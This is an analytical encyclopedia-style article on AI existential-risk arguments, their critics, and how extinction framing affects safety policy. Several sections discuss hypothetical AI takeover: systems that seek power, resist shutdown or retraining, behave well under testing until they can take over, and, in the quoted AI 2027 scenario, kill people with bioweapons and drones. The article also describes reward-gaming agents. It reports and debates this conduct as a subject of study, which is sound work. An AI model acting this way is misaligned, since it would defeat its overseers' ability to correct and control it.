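# Existential-risk framings of AI and their effects on safety policy priorities

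## What it means to frame AI as a threat to human survival

An existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is a risk that AI will cause human extinction or leave humanity with a permanently and drastically worse future. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have discussed the possibility since the 1950s, and since 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies have publicly warned of it. Critics, many of them AI researchers, argue that such warnings draw concern, money and legislation away from harms that AI already causes or helps cause, such as biased decisions, fraud, surveillance, job loss and harm to children. This objection, the distraction claim, is about how the warnings affect opinion, news, budgets and laws, which is a separate question from whether AI could end humanity.

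### Extinction and other permanent losses

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope (how many people they reach), intensity (how badly each person fares) and probability. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal. A bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically" cut back its potential. Probability here means the best estimate available at the time, so Bostrom counts the fear some people had before the first atomic test, that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, as an existential risk at that time, although such a fire was physically impossible.

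The definition covers more than extinction. Of Bostrom's four original categories, only "bangs" are sudden extinctions. In the other three, human life continues but can never develop further, an advanced civilisation arises in a stunted form, or one arises and slowly loses whatever made it worth having. He listed "badly programmed superintelligence" among the bangs, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. In his example, people ask such a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, later renamed the categories human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination, and observed that most discussion had dealt with extinction alone.

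The definition has some odd consequences. "Humanity" in the 2013 paper means Earth-originating intelligent life, so it would not be extinct if our descendants had altered themselves into another species. Never reaching the highest attainable level of technology counts as an existential catastrophe. One of Bostrom's examples is a stable world regime that blocks further technological change, so a permanent global ban on advanced AI might also qualify. The philosopher Hilary Greaves adds in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only in the heat death of the universe, so extinction can count as a catastrophe only if it comes early.

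Permanent loss of control to AI counts as an existential risk even if people survive. Humanity might live on for centuries, perhaps in comfort, while AI systems made every important decision and nobody could regain control. Public debate often confuses this with extinction. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, called his figure close to one from a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. The typical respondent in that survey gave a 5 percent chance of extinction "or similarly severe outcomes", and 10 percent when the question was about humanity losing control. However, Hubinger's estimate was for everyone dying within ten years, whereas the survey also covered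 outcomes that people might survive.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, thinks the same policies make sense whether AI might kill 99 percent of people or all of them. That seems right for mass death, at least in practice, but it does not carry over to loss of control. Protecting against an engineered plague calls for vaccines and checks on laboratories, whereas preventing a gradual handover of control means limiting the decisions that people delegate to machines.

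### What a frame does

In the study of political communication, *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defined the term as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable). Writers who frame an issue typically define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement or recommend a remedy, and may do all four. Entman's example is American coverage of foreign news during the cold war. Reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side.

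The information a writer omits can matter as much as the information they include. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When they were described in terms of deaths, only 22 percent chose the same certain outcome, now presented as 400 people dying. Both descriptions were true, and calling a warning a frame does not imply that it is false. Entman also cautions that a frame in a text may not influence its readers, because what they notice depends on what they already believe.

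An existential-risk framing presents AI chiefly as a threat to human survival. The simplest example is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published in May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The problem it names is extinction, which is narrower than existential risk in Bostrom's sense. It gives the cause only as "from AI", without mentioning any company, user or government. It expresses moral judgement only through "should" and the comparison with nuclear war, and it blames nobody. The remedy, "mitigating", could mean a research grant, a licence or a ban.

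The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk was easy to sign because it said so little. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, but Meta's leaders did not. In the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, called for international cooperation on the scale of efforts against nuclear war and listed misuse and misinformation as immediate risks that also needed work. The statement does not rank extinction above present harms, so critics who say it pushed those harms aside have to show this from its effects.

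Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, had published a longer appeal that covered a wider mix of concerns. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and automate away all jobs, and whether people should develop minds that might replace them, or "risk loss of control of our civilization".

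Gebru, Bender and two colleagues replied within days to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The four had co-written *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) defined the problem as exploited workers, data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They attributed these harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" for profit. They held the builders responsible, not the artifacts, and called longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices, a "dangerous ideology". They wanted regulation that would require companies to label synthetic media, disclose training data and model architectures, and answer for what their products produce. They also wanted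 the people most affected to have a say.

The two statements differ most over the cause. People who believe the danger comes from AI will look for scientists who can control it, while people who believe it comes from companies will look for a regulator. Gebru and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the pause letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, including synthetic media. The letter does omit exploited labour and data theft, but its signatories raised propaganda and asked for watermarks, a proposal the four critics endorsed. The critics' stronger complaint was that imagined "powerful digital minds" overshadowed the letter's sensible recommendations, which is a complaint about salience in Entman's sense.

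### From Good to the warnings of 2026

The mathematician I. J. Good stated the core idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He supposed that a good enough machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion" that would lead either to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". He thought the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), he wrote that human survival "depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. That paper also contains his best-known line, which Gizmodo has reprinted, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. Quotations often omit his condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control.

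In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge called the intelligence explosion "the technological singularity" and predicted that the means to bring it about would exist within thirty years. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), trace today's debates to the science fiction of the 1990s. This is plausible as a history of the popular imagery, but Good had described both the mechanism and human extinction a generation earlier. A research organisation, the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), also grew up around the idea. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's explosion and sets out how the institute meant to reduce the danger.

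Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide readership in 2014, with its story of a machine that takes over the world's resources to make paper clips. The physicist Stephen Hawking and others also issued a warning that year. In 2023, the pause letter and the extinction statement brought what had been a specialist subject into the news. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 1,000 signatures on the pause letter and more than 350 on the extinction statement at the end of May; the pause letter has since gathered 31,810. International AI meetings in 2023 and 2024 focused on safety, but policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025).

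In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states their thesis. That year, the Future of Life Institute launched a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. 134,015 people have signed the call. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Colleagues who stayed, including Hubinger, publicly backed parts of what he wrote.

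### Four camps

Researchers who put extinction first fear misalignment, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. A misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone deliberately or as a side effect of pursuing its goals. Many people who believe this work on building AI. According to Goedecke, they reason that someone will build superintelligence anyway, so a careful group should do it first, and that a machine that shared human values might be the only way for humanity to survive in the long run. Yudkowsky and Soares have much the same fear but want everyone to stop trying to build superintelligence.

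Researchers who put present harms first distrust even the term "artificial intelligence." The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. In her account, it began in the 1950s as a marketing term that grouped unrelated projects to appeal to a funding agency, and it still influences how people allocate resources. Her co-author Margaret Mitchell made the moral case for addressing present harms in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

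The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", by which they mean one as large as electricity or the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject the picture of AI as a separate species, which they find in both utopian and dystopian writing. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative but expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They treat alignment as only one defence among many and consider society's resilience the most neglected. The writer Audrey Watters, also a critic of extinction talk, rejected the "normal technology" label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk on AI in education.

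People who want faster development argue that delay would hold back AI's benefits. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, pointed in 2023 to the uses of AI in education, healthcare and food, and called a government pause "awful innovation policy" (Fortune, 2023). The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* the same year that slowing AI would lead to deaths it could have prevented. Others stress rivalry between nations. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) describes President Trump telling the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, whereas Bostrom had used the word as a warning.

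These camps do not cover the whole debate, which can also be divided in other ways. Meredith Ringel Morris's *VET* (2026) classifies public talk about AI by valence, effectiveness and trajectory, and identifies narratives of hype, doom, denial and normalcy. The present-harms camp fits none of these four labels neatly, because its members can believe both that AI works badly and that it does great damage. The camps overlap on policy more than their language suggests. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) sets out measures that both sides named in its title could support, including independent audits and keeping AI from autonomous control of critical systems. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice jointly proposed American policies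 to address both current and future harms.

### The distraction claim, taken apart

Critics make the distraction claim in several forms, often together, though each needs different evidence. Sinha writes that the vocabulary of superintelligence misdirects public concern and derails law. Gebru and colleagues write of steering "the discourse". Brookings argues that because their resources are limited, researchers and policymakers should spend most of their time and energy on more urgent risks.

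| What may suffer | What would have to happen | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | People who hear extinction warnings worry less about present harms | Framing experiments, supported by repeated surveys |
| Media and political attention | Journalists and politicians turn from present harms to extinction | Counts of articles, speeches and summit agendas over time |
| Money and staff | Funders and employers move resources from present harms to extinction risk | Grants, budgets and hiring records |
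| Laws | Legislators and regulators do less about present harms than they otherwise would | Bills, statutes, enforcement and case studies of particular decisions |

Framing experiments are the best test of how a warning affects public concern. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different presentation of an issue, and compare their answers, so chance alone decides who reads the warning. But these experiments usually measure the effect of one text over a short time, and years of headlines may work differently. In counts of news coverage, a falling share of articles about present harms would not prove neglect, because the number of those articles can still rise if reporters write more about AI overall.

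Goedecke responds to the complaint that extinction risk distracts from other AI harms by arguing that people can worry about several risks at once. This may well be true of concern, and experiments can test it. It applies less well to budgets and parliamentary time, because a dollar or an hour spent on one problem cannot be spent on another. Even then, money for extinction risk does not necessarily come from work on other AI harms. A donor worried about extinction might otherwise have given to malaria research, in which case research on biased algorithms would have lost no funding. Funding records show what funders paid for, but not what they would have funded instead.

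Brookings argued for putting urgent harms first partly because it judged that superintelligence was remote and that AI agents could not do research even at the level of a human technician. A year later, Nolan reports, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI laboratories were asking for tools to slow automated AI development. Scarcity is still a reason to choose between priorities, but it is now a weaker reason to put urgent harms first.

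It is hard to show why a law did not advance. Entman describes one way framing can affect policy, using the debate before the 1991 Gulf War. American leaders argued over whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first, and journalists reported those two options. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait received so little publicity that it gained few supporters, and leaders felt no pressure to consider it. If extinction warnings have harmed other AI legislation in this way, there should be evidence that a bill on present harms lost its sponsors or its hearing to a bill on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time), and people involved should be able to explain why.

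## The arguments that advanced AI could end humanity, and the objections

Bostrom gave the classic argument that advanced AI could end humanity in *Superintelligence*, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have restated it many times since. They argue that AI systems can become far more capable than people. Such a system could have almost any goal, and it would have a reason to take power because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. Developers cannot yet reliably choose an AI system's goals or check what they are. A system that far outclassed humanity would therefore probably pursue something nobody intended, and people who tried to stop it would fail.

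Yudkowsky and Soares's book breaks this argument into three premises, according to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this is doomed. MIRI's research leaders, in the 2025 essay *The Problem*, put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments act aggressively and soon. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith accepted much of the same reasoning in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) but arrived at about 5 percent. People who agree on the outline can still differ this widely because each step has a weak version that is easy to accept and a strong version that is needed to conclude that extinction is nearly certain.

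### Capability beyond the human level

The argument starts from the premise that thinking minds exist, the first one listed in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptic's talk about Bostrom's book. If brains can think, machines presumably can too, and they need not share the brain's limits. Carlsmith points out that a human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and that its neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, roughly ten million times slower than a modern processor's clock. MIRI adds that engineers can enlarge an AI system by connecting more processors, whereas the width of the birth canal limited how large a brain could evolve. MIRI's precedents include AlphaGo Zero, a program that began with no knowledge of the board game Go and surpassed every human player in three days.

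Pocket calculators have been faster than people at long division for decades, but speed alone is not intelligence. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, goes further in *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Mueller considers the notion of general intelligence a fallacy, so he sees no clear sense in which machines could reach it and then exceed it. Carlsmith's version of the argument withstands this objection because it doesn't depend on general intelligence. It concerns only systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy, and that also make plans and understand what they could do with power over people.

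How fast machines would pass us is more doubtful. MIRI asserts in its essay that soon after AI can do a task at all, it vastly outstrips any human. When the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong as *The problem* (2025), a reader objected that this was false of chess, Go, mathematics, essay writing and programming. Chess programs, for example, played for decades before one beat a world champion. A defender of the essay granted in the comments that the passage was hyperbolic, and suggested saying instead that within a handful of years of AI reaching a professional standard, people usually can no longer compete.

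That correction matters because a few years with AI systems of roughly human ability would give researchers time to study them and use them for safety work. One of the critics on LessWrong thought a three-year window would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: what happens before the first superhuman system, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

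### Goals and intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, be combined with almost any final goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. As it becomes more intelligent, it gets better at losing, but it does not conclude that it ought to win or relieve poverty instead. If the thesis is right, we cannot count on a machine becoming kind just because it becomes more intelligent.

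In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) recalls that he doubted such scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He argued there that they confuse intelligence with motivation, and that people imagine a clever machine as a conqueror because the clever animals they know best evolved by competing with one another. Pinker and Bostrom agree more than either side tends to notice, since both deny that intelligence brings any particular goal with it. Pinker concludes that there is no reason to expect AI to want to dominate, while Bostrom concludes that there is no reason to expect it to be benevolent.

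The phrase "in principle" limits what the thesis can prove. Carlsmith, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that intelligence and goals might still be strongly correlated in practice. Companies train their systems largely on human writing and then reward them for behaviour that people approve of, so a future system's goals will not be a random pick from all possible goals. This training might make decent goals much more common than the thesis alone suggests, or it might only make systems good at appearing decent.

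### Why an AI system might take power

Bostrom answers Pinker with instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Money, for example, is useful both to a person who collects paintings and to one who wants to cure malaria. MIRI illustrates the idea with the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because captures help it win, not because it dislikes its opponent. Switching off an AI system or giving it a new goal would get in the way of its present goal, so the system has a reason to prevent either, even if it has no survival instinct.

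Mueller calls such arguments anthropomorphism because they attribute goals and a drive for self-preservation to machines that people built. MIRI anticipates this objection and uses "goal-oriented behaviour" to mean only that a system keeps steering events towards a particular outcome and adapts when blocked, whether or not it has feelings. MIRI argues that nobody can carry out a long, complicated project without behaving this way, so companies that want AI to manage such projects will deliberately build systems that do.

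The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power is useful but denies that catastrophe follows. He distinguishes three claims: that certain means would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue those means, and that they would pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Writers on AI risk usually defend the claim about usefulness and then rely on the claim about disempowerment. Thorstad could use more money for many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system would have to be almost completely indifferent to such things before it would accept the end of human control in exchange for more power.

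Some researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues studied agents that move among a finite number of states and collect a reward in each one. They defined the power an agent has in a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards if it acts as well as possible, counting later rewards for less. R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which Turner and colleagues subtract because power concerns the future. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

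Turner and colleagues then proved that having more options generally means having more power. If the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of all the futures open from another, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states will favour the first state as favour the second. Shutdown does badly on this measure because an agent that has shut down stays shut down. If an agent can either shut down or settle in one of nine other states, and the ten states carry ten different rewards, shutdown is the best choice in only a tenth of the possible arrangements of those rewards. They also conjectured that agents which plan far ahead would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

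Thorstad doubts that shuffling rewards reveals much about how a real agent would behave. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two values swapped would be a robber, and if we add blackmail and murder as options, most arrangements of the values describe a criminal. This does not make Thorstad more likely to commit a crime, because his values came from his upbringing and his capacity to learn, not from a random assignment.

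He also describes a variation called Dreamland, in which engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour entering it. This would give engineers an easy way to retire dangerous AI, unless an intelligent agent would recognise that all those states are much the same. In that case, the number of states was never a good way to predict what the agent would do.

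These objections seem right about the theorems. They also weaken MIRI's claim that most possible goals would be very bad for us, since a large number of bad goals does not make training likely to produce one. However, Thorstad wants evidence that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic power, which is more than Carlsmith's argument requires. Carlsmith supposes only that some deployed systems would. If companies release many different systems, a small minority might do enough damage, so how often training goes badly wrong matters more than the number of ways it could.

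### Choosing a goal and checking it

Engineers build a modern AI system by repeatedly adjusting a neural network until its outputs score well, rather than by writing goals into its code. MIRI sees two problems with this. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a target that captures what people want, and inner alignment is the problem of getting the system to adopt that target rather than something that merely coincided with it during training. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem and compares it to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced a taste for sugar and fat. That taste served our ancestors well but stopped doing so once junk food was invented.

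Researchers have seen both problems in small systems, and Thorstad collects several cases. One agent, rewarded for minimizing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when placed in a setting full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines the same kind of failure in a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone on Earth tumours to run trials of millions of untested compounds.

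Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is almost inevitable, since the usual definitions would include a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. But extinction requires extreme misalignment, and his examples of failure come from very simple agents, whereas language models understand a great deal about what people mean by their instructions. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, and it refused for the right moral reasons.

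MIRI replies that a system can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without sharing their values. A trainer can teach a tiger not to bite, but the tiger still won't care whether the trainer lives. A capable system with bad goals would also have good reason to behave well until it could take over, so good conduct in a test shows little about what it would do with power. This is a fair answer to Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o, which shows what the model says about an atrocity, not what a more powerful system would do. But MIRI discounts nearly all reassuring behaviour in advance while still treating bad behaviour as a warning. Anyone who fully accepts this reasoning will find it hard to name a behavioural test that could lower their estimate of the risk.

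Commenters on *The problem* debated this point, which they called the "first critical try". One defender of the essay compared AI to a dragon that a city raises from a hatchling. However slowly the dragon grows, one day it becomes able to burn the city down, and everything its keepers know about it comes from the time when it could not. Perhaps two dozen things change when it gains that ability. Even if the keepers spot half of them early and foresee half of the rest, six surprises remain.

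A critic answered that people routinely apply evidence from one setting to another, and that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Another participant said that crash tests are good evidence because the cars on the road are nearly identical to the ones tested, whereas no chamber on Earth reproduces everything a satellite will meet in orbit. The critic thought AI is different because the system might be working against its testers, and could then hide the faults they are looking for. If it isn't, careful testing should catch many faults. Evidence about whether present systems deceive their testers is therefore more useful here than further analogies.

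### How every human could die

For the final step, MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than we do and never rest. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week, and MIRI expects them to beat us as easily as a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century. MIRI concedes that experiments take time no matter how fast the scientists think. But it expects a superintelligence to plan as carefully as the designers of space probes, and to work with microbes or tiny machines, which reproduce and yield results quickly.

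People would then die for one of several reasons. The system might kill us to stop us from building a second superintelligence with different goals, or it might use the air, water and sunlight we need to live. Its factories might also heat the planet until nothing could survive. Some optimists cite the economic law of comparative advantage, which holds that a stronger party can still gain from trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that people stopped trading with horses once they had cars, and turned the surplus horses into glue.

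Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist, argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that these arguments leave out the hard part, explaining how machines could kill every last person. He expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, though not soon. Even if superintelligent machines wanted to take over and had somehow made it impossible to unplug them, he thinks someone would still have to explain how they could cause extinction. He has never seen anyone who predicts extinction do so with any sophistication, and he says these people know nothing about how wars work. He found the account in Yudkowsky and Soares's book unconvincing. Mueller similarly objects to the assumption that superior calculation brings unlimited physical power.

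MIRI answers that one can predict a defeat without predicting the moves, as a beginner can when playing the chess engine Stockfish. The comparison is of limited help because chess players start with equal armies, see the whole board and can win by trapping a single king. People, however, start with nearly all the factories, power stations and weapons, and killing everyone is much harder than checkmate. MIRI is right that not knowing how extinction would happen does not make it improbable, but that ignorance is no reason to think it probable.

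*AI 2027* describes one way AI could end humanity. In a scene that Pinker quotes, a superintelligent AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and then finds that the remaining people are in the way. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed, triggers them with a chemical spray once almost everyone is infected, and hunts down the survivors with drones. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the scenario, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three.

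Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, argues in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction would not be easy. People live almost everywhere, and there are so many of them that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of all eight billion would leave 800,000 alive. RAND studied the question in 2025 and concluded that, to cause extinction, an AI system would need to have that aim, control the physical systems needed, conceal its intentions or persuade people to help, and keep running with nobody left to maintain it. According to ConsumerAffairs' summary of the findings, *RAND Scientist*, pandemics are a greater threat than nuclear war or climate change, and extinction through AI is possible but extremely difficult.

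The drones in *AI 2027* are an answer to Vermeer's arithmetic, but the AI in the story has them only because it already runs much of the world's industry. By that point people would have lost control, and if the loss were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition even if no killing followed. Marcus and Vermeer therefore give good reasons to doubt that everyone will be dead within a few years, but much weaker reasons to doubt that AI could permanently take power from us, which is all Carlsmith argues.

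Advanced AI may endanger humanity even if it obeys people. In *ASI existential risk*, a talk on why experts disagree, Michael Nielsen (2025) attributes the danger to the power that superintelligence would confer and to how much easier it would become to create dangerous technologies. For example, a group of people could use an obedient AI to design a plague. Nielsen thinks that many people dismiss existential risk because they find rogue AI implausible, and that much alignment research, though well meant, speeds up the arrival of catastrophic capabilities. Vermeer's arithmetic also applies to a human-made plague, so this route too is more likely to end in mass death than in extinction.

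### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set the argument out as six claims about the years up to 2070. He gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability, given the earlier claims | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building powerful AI systems that plan and understand power becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
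| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building safe ones is much harder than building ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

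He explains why his figures are neither very high nor very low. He gives incentives only 80 percent because collections of specialised programs, none of which plans or thinks strategically, might do most of the useful work. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, so he expects companies and governments to try hard to prevent it, and to have seen smaller accidents first. Even after such damage, the world might regain control. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and societies have held back from cloning people despite facing no technical barrier.

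Because the figures are multiplied together, changing any one of them changes the total in proportion. Raising the 40 percent for the difficulty of building safe systems to 80 percent would double the total to about 10 percent, and lowering it to 10 percent would reduce the total to 1.3 percent. A reader who is now certain that the relevant systems will be feasible by 2070 can replace the first 65 percent with 100 and get 7.9 percent. A reader persuaded by Thorstad might lower the chance of damaging power-seeking from 65 percent to 10 and get 0.8 percent.

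In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent but did not change the six original figures. A modest change to those figures would produce that increase, such as raising both of the 40 percent figures to 57 percent. He had also tried low and high values for every claim, which gave totals from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. Reaching 90 percent with the same six claims would require an average of about 98 percent on each.

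Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make an estimate too low. People are reluctant to call anything more than 90 percent likely, and six steps at 90 percent give 53 percent, while twelve give 28 percent. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People also find it hard to suppose that the earlier claims are true when they judge the next one. Carlsmith put the chance of damaging power-seeking at 65 percent, assuming that companies already had strong reasons to deploy unsafe systems. Somebody who forgot that condition and wrote 20 percent would get a total of 1.6 percent. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the claims were false, for example if curious scientists built dangerous systems without any strong incentive. Carlsmith thought this might justify adding a percentage point or two.

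To check whether splitting the argument into many steps had lowered his estimate, Carlsmith cut the argument to three claims, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. The product was again about 5 percent, but he was so used to the longer version that the agreement proves little. Shorter arguments can also make estimates too high, because they hide how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith had other reasons to suspect that his estimate was too high. Most of the people he discussed the subject with already worried about it, and he had a general sense that such specific pictures of the future tend to be wrong. The form of the calculation probably lowers the total somewhat, but nobody can say by how much, and disagreement over individual steps makes a far larger difference.

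Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, would throw out the numbers altogether. He says that people at AI companies put probabilities on things they have no framework for estimating, and he compares this to a late-night conversation in a student dormitory. Carlsmith would concede part of this, since he calls his own figures unstable and asks readers to hold them lightly. He still prefers them to phrases such as "significant risk" because they let people see where they disagree. The table is most useful for finding those disagreements and much less useful as a forecast.

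### Losing control by degrees

Carlsmith's total leaves out every catastrophe in which AI systems do not themselves seek power. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that the usual debate overlooks a class of these called accumulative risks. It focuses on decisive risks, which are single sudden events, typically a takeover by a superintelligence. Accumulative risks build up from smaller harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of trust in information. These harms make one another worse and weaken a society's ability to recover, until a shock that a more resilient society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

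Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a quieter process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot run without people. Employers need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a ruler who cares nothing for the public has to keep enough people healthy and willing to cooperate. That dependence weakens as AI takes over the work. A state that raised most of its revenue from automated companies could neglect its citizens more safely, as some oil-funded states do today. Companies enriched by automation could press governments to remove the remaining obstacles to it, and AI-generated culture could make the change seem natural.

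In this account, every AI might do exactly what its owner asked, without deceiving anyone, and people might still find after some decades that they could no longer influence the institutions that decide how they live. Solving the technical alignment problem would therefore not be enough to prevent this outcome. The account also doesn't involve extreme misalignment or the killing of everyone, the stages of the classic argument that Thorstad, Marcus and Vermeer criticize most strongly.

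One objection is that people would notice the danger and stop, as they did with nuclear power and human cloning. But those technologies caused visible accidents or crossed a clear moral line, whereas a slow loss of human influence would involve no single accident like Chernobyl. The first company or country to hold back would also fall behind its competitors. MIRI argues that in its own scenario, shutting down advanced AI becomes more expensive as the world economy grows more dependent on it.

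Whether such a loss would be permanent is harder to establish. People have broken up concentrations of power many times, and citizens whom nobody needed as workers might still have votes and property. But past movements often succeeded because workers could strike and soldiers could refuse to fire, which works only against rulers who need workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that people could lose much of their bargaining power, but the claim that they would lose it forever is still largely conjecture.

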